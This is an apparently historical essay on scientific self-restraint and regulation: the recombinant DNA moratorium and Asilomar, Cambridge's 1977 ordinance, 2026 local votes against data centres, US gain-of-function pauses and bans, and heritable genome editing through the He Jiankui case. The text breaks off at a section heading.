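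The signers were also giving up work of their own, so rivals had less reason to suspect a trick than if the request had come from scientists who had fallen behind. Cohen and Boyer had the most productive method in the field, and Berg had already lost a discovery by holding back. But the leaders still competed in some ways. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques, and Yi finds that Berg knew about the effort. The letter covered only experiments, so the filing did not violate it.

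Scientists' dependence on public grants probably explains less about the moratorium than about the rules that followed. The signers asked NIH for advice and guidelines but did not ask it to cut off funding. NIH did not apply the interim rules to federally supported laboratories until after Asilomar. Scientists may still have complied with the moratorium because they expected their main funder to take an interest.

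The moratorium probably held mainly because scientists gave up little by waiting. The letter did not restrict most biological research, and scientists knew that a meeting early the next year would take up the question. Watson had suggested that meeting partly to limit the delay. Three panels also needed the time to draft proposals for the conference. The complaints at Asilomar after only seven months suggest that many scientists would not have complied for three years.

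### Rules written by the people they governed

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that they were "not competent" to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. Later critics charged that scientists had reduced a public question to a technical one and written their own rules to keep legislators away.

The scientists did want to avoid outside control. Lederberg openly raised the threat of legislation, and the lawyers' warnings helped produce the final vote. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, describes Watson's campaign from 1975 against any law on recombinant DNA. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists.

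If the aim was to keep politicians out, the plan nearly failed. Press reports from Asilomar helped start a national argument, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium in 1976. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, none of which became law. One proposal included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have created a licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists.

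Berg and Singer count avoiding restrictive national legislation as a benefit. They argue that officials could loosen guidelines as evidence came in, whereas strict regulations often stay in place after a risk turns out to be small. The relaxations after 1978 support them. But their argument does not answer Capron's, because a body with public members can write flexible rules just as well as a conference of specialists can. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) nonetheless take the first NIH Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

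Berg was less certain at the height of the dispute. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

Historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 paid more attention to commerce. Yi doubts that the rules did much to restrain the race to copy valuable genes, and argues that by the late 1970s worries about patents and competition were outweighing worries about safety. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can benefit from clear rules even when some researchers break them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare Asilomar with the Biological Weapons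 Convention, a treaty that took effect a month later. The treaty dealt with the deliberate use of disease as a weapon, which the Asilomar organisers had chosen not to discuss.

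## The 1976 moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

At Asilomar, Capron had told the scientists that society should weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits. Sixteen months later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to do this for the laboratories in the city. It asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to stop some recombinant DNA experiments while a board of residents studied them, and then made its own rules city law.

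### Harvard's laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory rated P3, the second-highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. In February 1976 it used the classified pages of a local newspaper to announce a public meeting. The notice, as Scheffler recounts, described a plan to renovate space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

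Harvard biologists raised the first objections. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch an infection, and Carroll Williams said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory. When a Harvard committee reviewed the plan, worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe. On 8 June one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard" in the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper.

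Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to make a car park. These fights helped him politically, but his supporters in industrial East Cambridge had reason to care where other people put hazardous work, because they lived beside it. Vellucci suspected that his own father had died of a disease he got from working in the city.

### The hearings and the vote

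The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci told the witnesses to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room would not understand scientific abbreviations.

Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist, spoke for the university, and NIH sent Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers. Between the hearings, Berg (1976) wrote to the council that the research would revolutionise biology and eventually benefit medicine. Opponents included Hubbard, the Nobel-winning Harvard biologist George Wald and the activist group Science for the People.

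Councillors asked whether the risk was zero. The scientists answered in probabilities, which the audience received poorly, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in a crowded city. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the work were done there. The dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor.

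Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that Vellucci initially wanted to ban the riskier experiments for two years. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) describes it as a "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but the 1976 account is probably right, since the activists complained that lower-risk work was continuing at both universities. They thought this work might be just as dangerous because it was done without physical barriers.

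Time pointed out that the universities had no legal duty to comply. Harvard gave up little at first because it had not yet built its P3 laboratory, while MIT already had one. The council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months, partly because it wanted an environmental impact statement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

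Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, admires the scientists for pausing. But he recalls that residents took the pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not accept limits on safe work. The signers of the Berg letter had faced much the same problem.

### The citizens' review board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different walks of life for the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

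Sullivan's board had nine members, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a nun who worked for a hospital. One member was a doctor with expertise in infectious disease, but none did biological research. The board was not entirely neutral, because one member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People.

The board met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Members visited laboratories and had Wald debate David Baltimore of MIT. They thought of themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". They were still willing to accept research with extra precautions, although that standard, taken literally, would rule out almost any new research.

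In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. It set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. George Church, who was then doing recombinant DNA research at Harvard, says the debate also left out deliberate misuse, as Asilomar had.

The result counts against the view that only specialists can write workable rules for research. However, the board started from the specialists' rules and mostly added to them. Writing containment rules from scratch would have been much harder for a lay board.

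### What the ordinance added

The council passed the ordinance on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci had proposed an amendment to ban the research completely. When the amendment failed, he voted for the ordinance.

Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it, which closed a gap in the NIH Guidelines.

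| | NIH Guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Laboratories with NIH funding | Everyone doing such experiments in the city |
| P3 experiments | Did not always need weakened bacteria | Needed bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard |
| P4 experiments | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Oversight | A biohazards committee at each institution | The same, with a community member, plus a city committee that could visit laboratories |
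| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

Laboratories also had to train their staff, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect escaped bacteria in workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee still had to approve the change. A year of daily fines would have totaled $73,000. Harvard could have paid that, so closure was the more serious threat.

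The Crimson calls these rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, but the difference mattered to some scientists. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden work that NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists worked elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was unsympathetic. He thought that if researchers lacked safe enough organisms for an experiment, they had a reason to create them.

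In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance when it passed another one, and by the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The mistake was discovered only in 1980, when the company Biogen wrote to ask about the rules. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH Guidelines to keep their grants, so the lapse probably made little difference to them.

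### Copies elsewhere and the failed federal bills

Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research before Cambridge did, but the Cambridge hearings attracted far more attention. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws, according to Cambridge Day. Berg travelled the country speaking to city councils and university boards to prevent what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research.

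Congress considered national rules at the same time. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed in early 1977 to fine and imprison violators, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a licensing commission, according to Distillations. A federal interagency committee also recommended legislation in March 1977. The scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. The reassuring evidence about *E. coli* K-12 probably made the bills seem less urgent.

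Private companies therefore remained outside the federal rules just as they were starting to make drugs with recombinant DNA. Some Massachusetts towns regulated them locally, and Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own regulations by 2024. In the mid-1980s the state's highest court ruled in a case about toxic chemicals that federal law did not override stricter local health rules, which strengthened the towns' position.

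### Did the rules help the biotechnology industry?

About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry there. Scheffler explains that the ordinance could have done this by reassuring lenders. Laboratories were expensive to build and hard to use for anything else, and banks worried that a hostile town might block a laboratory after they had lent money for it. In Cambridge, lenders could ask the biohazards committee for documents showing that a company had passed its review.

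The best evidence comes from Biogen's internal papers. In 1980 an investor warned the company that the Cambridge committee would limit its work. A Biogen vice president still preferred Cambridge, because the battle there "has been fought" while the surrounding towns were uncertain. But Biogen's scientific advisers also considered it essential to be near Harvard or MIT, and the vice president had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville. The 1977 ordinance was not in force at the time, so Biogen seems to have cared more that Cambridge had already had the debate than about any particular rule.

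Biogen then helped shape the replacement ordinance. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not a full annual permit review, which could have shut down an expensive plant. The council passed the ordinance in 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to share the cost of enforcement.

The experience of another company, Genetics Institute, is more mixed. Its founder, Ptashne, first chose a site in Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a hearing in January 1981, and officials there proposed an ordinance stricter than Cambridge's. The company withdrew, and Somerville's mayor told The Harvard Crimson that he thought the proposed ordinance was the reason. The company then opened in Boston, which also had no settled rules, and met more opposition. In 1982 it moved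 to Cambridge, where the rules were settled.

Biotechnology also grew quickly in California, where companies such as Genentech chose towns with lighter regulation, so the industry could do well without a Cambridge-style ordinance. Cambridge's rules probably affected where companies settled within the Boston area, but companies came to the area mainly because of Harvard and MIT.

Local politicians also came to like the industry. David Clem, a councillor who had questioned the scientists in 1976, became the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023). By 1982 Vellucci was privately telling the chief executive of Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes.

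### Data centres on the ballot in 2026

American towns are now using local powers against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

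As in Cambridge, residents objected to work that burdened them but mostly benefited other people. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) adds land use and local control. Some politicians want states to act too. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

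A town can stop construction on its own land if it acts early enough. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 percent to 14, when at least one project was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Ballotpedia (2026) reports that residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, started a ballot initiative after their council approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in August 2025. By the time the initiative passed, by two to one, construction was under way, and business groups challenged the result in court.

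Cambridge residents mostly feared that an organism would escape from a nearby laboratory into their sewers or homes, so moving the riskiest experiments to another state made Cambridge safer. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for electricity, but it cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere, and its residents can still use that model or be harmed by it.

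If enough towns refuse new data centres, they might slow the growth of computing capacity, but this would slow ordinary AI services as well as training, and existing data centres would keep running. A town with a data centre could try to follow Cambridge more closely by regulating the computation inside it. But the developer could run the job at another site without moving its researchers, whereas Harvard's biologists had to find laboratory space elsewhere.

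## The gain-of-function pauses from 2012 to 2026

### Bird flu in ferrets

The genetic methods that had worried Berg were routine by 2011, when two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets to study how a disease might spread among people and other mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but people caught it only by handling or eating infected poultry. A version that spread through the air between people might cause a terrible pandemic.

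The two NIH-supported teams, led by Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know how pandemic flu viruses might evolve. Schmidt (2021) reports in *Gain-of-function research* that a few mutations were enough to let the virus spread through the air. The altered viruses also seemed less deadly, since none of the ferrets that caught them through the air died.

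Scientists first argued about whether to publish the results. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, initially recommended leaving out the exact mutations so that nobody could copy the viruses. It later changed its mind, and both papers appeared with some revisions in the spring of 2012, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the work, acknowledged that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic but thought the benefits far outweighed the risk.

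In January 2012, during this argument, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They kept to the pause for about a year and ended it themselves in January 2013. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government did not publish its new rules until 21 February, so laboratories with American funding had to wait a little longer.

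The influenza researchers paused their own work, as the signers of the Berg letter had in 1974. But Berg's group had asked for a halt before anyone was known to have done the experiments they feared most. Fouchier and Kawaoka stopped after their experiments had succeeded, so their pause could only delay follow-up studies. Critics of the research also had no say in when the pause ended.

### Laboratory accidents and the funding pause of 2014

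In June 2014, a safety lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta exposed as many as 75 of its staff to anthrax. A few weeks later, government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The CDC had also contaminated a fairly harmless bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory.

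These accidents mattered to the debate because they had happened in some of the country's most respected laboratories, though none involved a gain-of-function experiment. One of the CDC laboratories in the anthrax accident worked at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. Fouchier and Kawaoka had done their ferret experiments at the same level.

On 17 October the government announced its funding pause, which was mandatory only for contractors and new grants. It covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that researchers could reasonably expect to make the viruses more dangerous.

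Few projects met this description. According to the Congressional Research Service, Fauci's institute sent letters to at least 14 institutions under 18 grants or contracts, equivalent to less than 2 percent of the 1,008 grants the institute had issued in the 2013 fiscal year. The Service expected the pause to affect mainly one narrow field, where it might delay results, drive researchers into other subjects or move the work abroad.

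The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgent for public health or national security. NIH eventually counted 21 affected projects and exempted 10, leaving 11 paused. NIH director Francis Collins acknowledged in 2017 that the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The exemptions made the pause easier to sustain for three years because officials could release individual projects without ending it.

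### A review that could not agree on the risk

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The advisory board would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them, and the board would give the government its final advice. NIH also commissioned a risk–benefit study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The consultants mostly compared altered viruses with natural strains, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor for reliable estimates of absolute risk.

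Scientists who estimated the absolute risk disagreed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading critic of the experiments, and his colleague Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

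These estimates differ by a factor of millions. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on past infections in American high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions made an infection far less likely. At a 2015 workshop, Fouchier said of Lipsitch's calculations, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Neither side could test its estimate without many more years of accident records.

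The benefits were just as hard to measure. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, with the philosopher Don Howard, argued in 2014 that reviewers should count new knowledge as a benefit even when nobody could quantify it. They thought this might justify taking more risk. But one could use that argument to defend almost any experiment, which limits its value as a guide to policy.

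Lipsitch and two colleagues, Nicholas Evans and Meira Levinson, started from the ethics of experiments on people. A volunteer in a drug trial can agree to the risk, but people outside the laboratory are exposed to the risk of a pandemic without being asked. They therefore wanted to apply a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments drawn up after the Second World War. The rule allows an experiment only if scientists cannot get the results in any other way. Researchers can sometimes learn similar things from weakened viruses or parts of a virus, which cannot cause a pandemic. The rule is also practical, because reviewers can compare two experiments without knowing the exact chance of an accident.

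In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House issued its policy guidance on what agencies' review systems should contain. The pause continued for another 11 months while the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, wrote its own framework. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the department published the framework.

### Three projects in seven years

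The 2017 framework applied to any pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, not only the three kinds of virus in the pause. If NIH wanted to fund a project that it expected to create or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen, it had to refer the project to a departmental committee. The committee could approve the project, ask for changes or advise against it, and NIH made the final decision. The framework did not cover natural strains, or work to sequence pathogens or develop vaccines.

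Scientists whose work had stopped were relieved, although experts told CIDRAP that the framework still did not settle how journals should publish sensitive results (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Collins did not consider the framework a significant change. That was fair for the projects he had exempted, but the framework also gave the department a standing procedure for reviewing future proposals.

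By early 2025, The New Atlantis could count only three projects that had gone through the committee's review. Two had been under way before the pause and resumed. The committee approved the third with changes, but the project's funding went to alternative approaches instead. The committee is not known to have rejected any project outright.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a persistent critic of the research, concluded in 2021 that NIH was failing to refer projects. Scientists may also have stopped proposing experiments they expected the committee to question. Either could explain the small number of reviews, and outsiders had little evidence to decide between them because the committee met in private.

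Casadevall, who supported some of the research, also objected to the secrecy. He suggested publishing the committee's documents and conclusions while withholding the reviewers' names, as scientific journals often do. Naming reviewers was a concern because some coronavirus researchers had received death threats by then.

### The dispute after COVID-19

In January 2020 the government asked its advisory board to review the 2017 framework. The board set the review aside to work on the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government renewed its request two years later. By then the subject had become partisan. Some officials and scientists suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, although most scientists still thought it had probably come from animals.

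In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of having funded work in Wuhan that violated the 2014 pause. Fauci replied that the experiments were not gain-of-function research. Schmidt found no consensus among scientists about whether the pause had covered the work, and no evidence that NIH-funded research had caused the pandemic.

The pandemic also showed a problem with focusing on the deadliest pathogens. The new coronavirus killed a tiny fraction of the people it infected, but it infected so many that millions died. In an article on the board's proposals, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that this strengthened the case for overseeing a wider range of viruses. The board published its recommendations in March 2023.

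The White House released a policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later, that combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for dual-use research, whose results someone could also use to make a weapon. More experiments would need special review, but fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Projects to recreate extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny.

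Lipsitch, one of the government's most persistent critics, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. His grade was a sign that the government and its critics were closer than they had been for years.

### The executive order of May 2025

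President Trump overturned this compromise before anyone could see how it worked. In an executive order of 5 May 2025, he told officials to replace the 2024 policy within 90 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH announced it would terminate such projects in countries of concern and countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

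NIH made the pause much wider by including some projects that its own specialists did not consider dangerous gain-of-function research. Staff at Fauci's former institute listed the projects that might fall under the order's definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

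By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, found that at least 22 of them involved tuberculosis and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an accident with it is much less likely than one with a new influenza virus to cause a sudden pandemic.

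Reactions to the order did not follow the old division between virologists and their critics. Lipsitch cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad. In July the American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting that the suspensions had stopped research that was already subject to close review and had long been considered essential to public health.

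### From a pause to a funding ban

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline in Trump's order. It prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous category of research, which the government had previously reviewed case by case. A project falls into this category if it is likely enough to produce at least one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society.

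- It makes a biological agent more harmful.
- It weakens immunity or the effect of a vaccine against the agent.
- It makes the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect.
- It makes the agent hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread.
- It changes which species or tissues the agent can infect.
- It makes people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent.
- It recreates an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

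The first outcome includes making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Computer modelling remains legal to fund even if researchers use it to design a new agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ban applies once researchers want to make the agent in a laboratory.

Work that might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding, but only after a single national review body has advised that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers must state in writing whether their project needs this review. The body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that no review is needed, which responds to Ebright's complaint that risky projects never reached the reviewers. It must report on its recommendations each year but can withhold sensitive details.

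Researchers who get an unexpected result that may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institutions can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. This is far harsher than the 2014 pause, which only asked existing grant holders to stop. The penalty for failing to recognise a banned result may also discourage experiments whose results are hard to predict, including harmless ones.

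The new policy did not immediately end the 2025 pause. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would be lifted once agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still showed the flagged projects as paused. By then they had been on hold for more than a year, pending rules that were due within three months of the order.

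### Why the definition keeps failing

Evans told Schmidt that "no one agrees on what" gain-of-function research is, partly because a laboratory can create a dangerous pathogen in several ways and each simple definition misses some of them. A list of dangerous pathogens leaves out harmless ones that an experiment might make dangerous, and a rule based on researchers' intent misses accidents. In the early 2000s, for example, two Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice instead produced a more lethal mousepox virus.

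Restricting the technique does not solve the problem either. An experiment that weakens a dangerous virus involves no gain of function, but a worker could still catch the original virus and start an outbreak. The 2014 pause relied on what researchers could reasonably expect, which at least covered foreseeable accidents, but it left the first judgment to the people who wanted to do the experiment or the agency that wanted to fund it.

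Critics argue that these gaps let risky work through. They often cite the Wuhan experiments on bat coronaviruses, which NIH funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and considered outside both the pause and the 2017 framework. Much of the dispute is over whether "SARS" in the 2014 announcement meant one virus or all its close relatives. The wording allowed NIH's narrow reading, so the critics have a good case against the wording whether or not they are right about the experiments.

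Virologists complain that vague definitions stop useful work. Casadevall believes that only gain-of-function experiments could have taught scientists that H5N1 could spread through the air among mammals. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who pioneered the methods used in Wuhan, says those methods helped him identify high-risk coronaviruses and test drugs against them. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training before it risks prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat disease.

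There is little evidence that gain-of-function research has produced large benefits. The scientists Schmidt interviewed struggled to name many important discoveries from it. Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary biologist, observed that the work in Wuhan had done nothing to stop a pandemic that began in the same city. Research can be useful without preventing every outbreak, but predicting pandemics was the main reason supporters gave for taking the risk.

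The virologists' complaint is much stronger against the 2025 pause than against the 2014 pause. The 2014 pause affected few projects and allowed exemptions for urgent work. The 2025 pause stopped many tuberculosis studies that did not resemble the ferret experiments. For example, the new policy could prohibit a scientist from studying a drug-resistant strain to learn how resistance develops if officials thought the strain might do serious harm.

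That condition will probably decide how much research the ban stops. The policy defines serious harm to include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, a loss of trade, or damage to farming or tourism. Officials could apply this definition to many ordinary pathogens. But they are also supposed to weigh the benefits of research that leads to medical treatments, which might let them approve experiments that critics expected the ban to stop. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch warns that the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials carry it out.

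## Calls for a moratorium on heritable genome editing since 2015

NIH could pause the ferret experiments because it funded them. A fertility clinic that wanted to edit embryos could charge the parents, so scientists worried about heritable genome editing have mostly had to appeal to governments and to one another. They began doing so in earnest in 2015, three years after biologists introduced CRISPR-Cas9, a tool simple enough for a fertility clinic to use. It cuts DNA at a chosen point so that a cell can delete or rewrite the sequence there.

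The bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii reviewed 39 countries in 2014 and found that 29 already banned heritable genome editing, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, reports that 25 of these countries ban it through legislation and four, including China, through guidelines that are harder to enforce.

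### What scientists asked for in 2015

On 12 March 2015, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists, in *Nature*, to stop editing human embryos, even for research. Lanphier ran a company developing treatments that edit patients' own cells, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents such companies. He and his co-authors feared that a public outcry over edited embryos would hold back these treatments. A group that had met in Napa, California, that January took a milder position in *Science*. Its members included David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing.

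Other organisations soon took positions, several of which appear in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, a review of the ethical debate.

| Who, in 2015 | On edited pregnancies | On editing embryos in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and co-authors | A voluntary moratorium | Stop this too |
| The Napa group | "Strongly discouraged" | Encourage it if it is transparent |
| International Society for Stem Cell Research | A moratorium | Support it |
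| NIH | "A line that should not be crossed" | No NIH funding |
| Organisers of the December summit | "Irresponsible" for now | Proceed under legal and ethical rules |

UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a moratorium that year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

Lanphier's wider request failed almost at once. In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Most later calls for a moratorium did not cover laboratory research.

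The summit met in Washington in December, with Baltimore as chair of the organising committee and Berg, Doudna and the geneticist Eric Lander among its members. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), set two main conditions for starting a pregnancy with edited cells. Scientists had to resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The committee also wanted to revisit the matter regularly. It avoided the word "moratorium", although a stop with conditions and regular review is close to one.

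In February 2017 a committee of the US academies went further towards allowing trials. The National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017) reports that the committee said "caution does not mean prohibition" and set seven conditions. For example, the parents must have no reasonable alternative, the edited gene must cause or strongly predispose to a serious disease, and researchers must plan to follow the family for generations.

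The seven conditions included continuing public input but not a societal consensus. This made them much easier to meet, since a consensus can't be planned the way a safety study can. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council noticed the change and thought opinion had moved from forbidding heritable genome editing until the risks were known to permitting it once they were.

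### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The fathers in his experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. Parents in this position have other ways to avoid passing on the virus, so the children faced the risks of editing for little benefit. There is no proof that the edits protect them.

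Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had secretly assembled a team in June 2016 and started recruiting couples in March 2017, according to *Making sense of it all*, an article on the ethics of the case. Xinhua reported in *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) that the team recruited eight couples and that two of the women gave birth to three babies in all. He Jiankui broke several existing rules.

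- China's guidelines on assisted reproduction prohibited changing the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction.
- Its 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells ruled out clinical trials of heritable editing.
- People with HIV could not use assisted reproduction, so the team had other people take their blood tests.
- The experiment needed approval from an ethics committee, and the team forged the certificate.

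The 2003 guidelines carried no specific criminal penalty, as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. This may be why prosecutors used a general law against practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Liu compares these sentences with maximums of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct. A year after the verdict, China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

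Ishii had warned in March 2015 that China prohibited embryo editing but did not strictly enforce similar rules. The academies' more permissive report is harder to blame for He Jiankui's experiment. It came out a month before he began recruiting, but he had assembled his team eight months before the report. His experiment also failed the report's first condition, because the couples had alternatives to editing.

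The summit's organisers called the experiment irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but they also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Some of their colleagues thought this was the wrong response to a scandal.

### The proposal of March 2019

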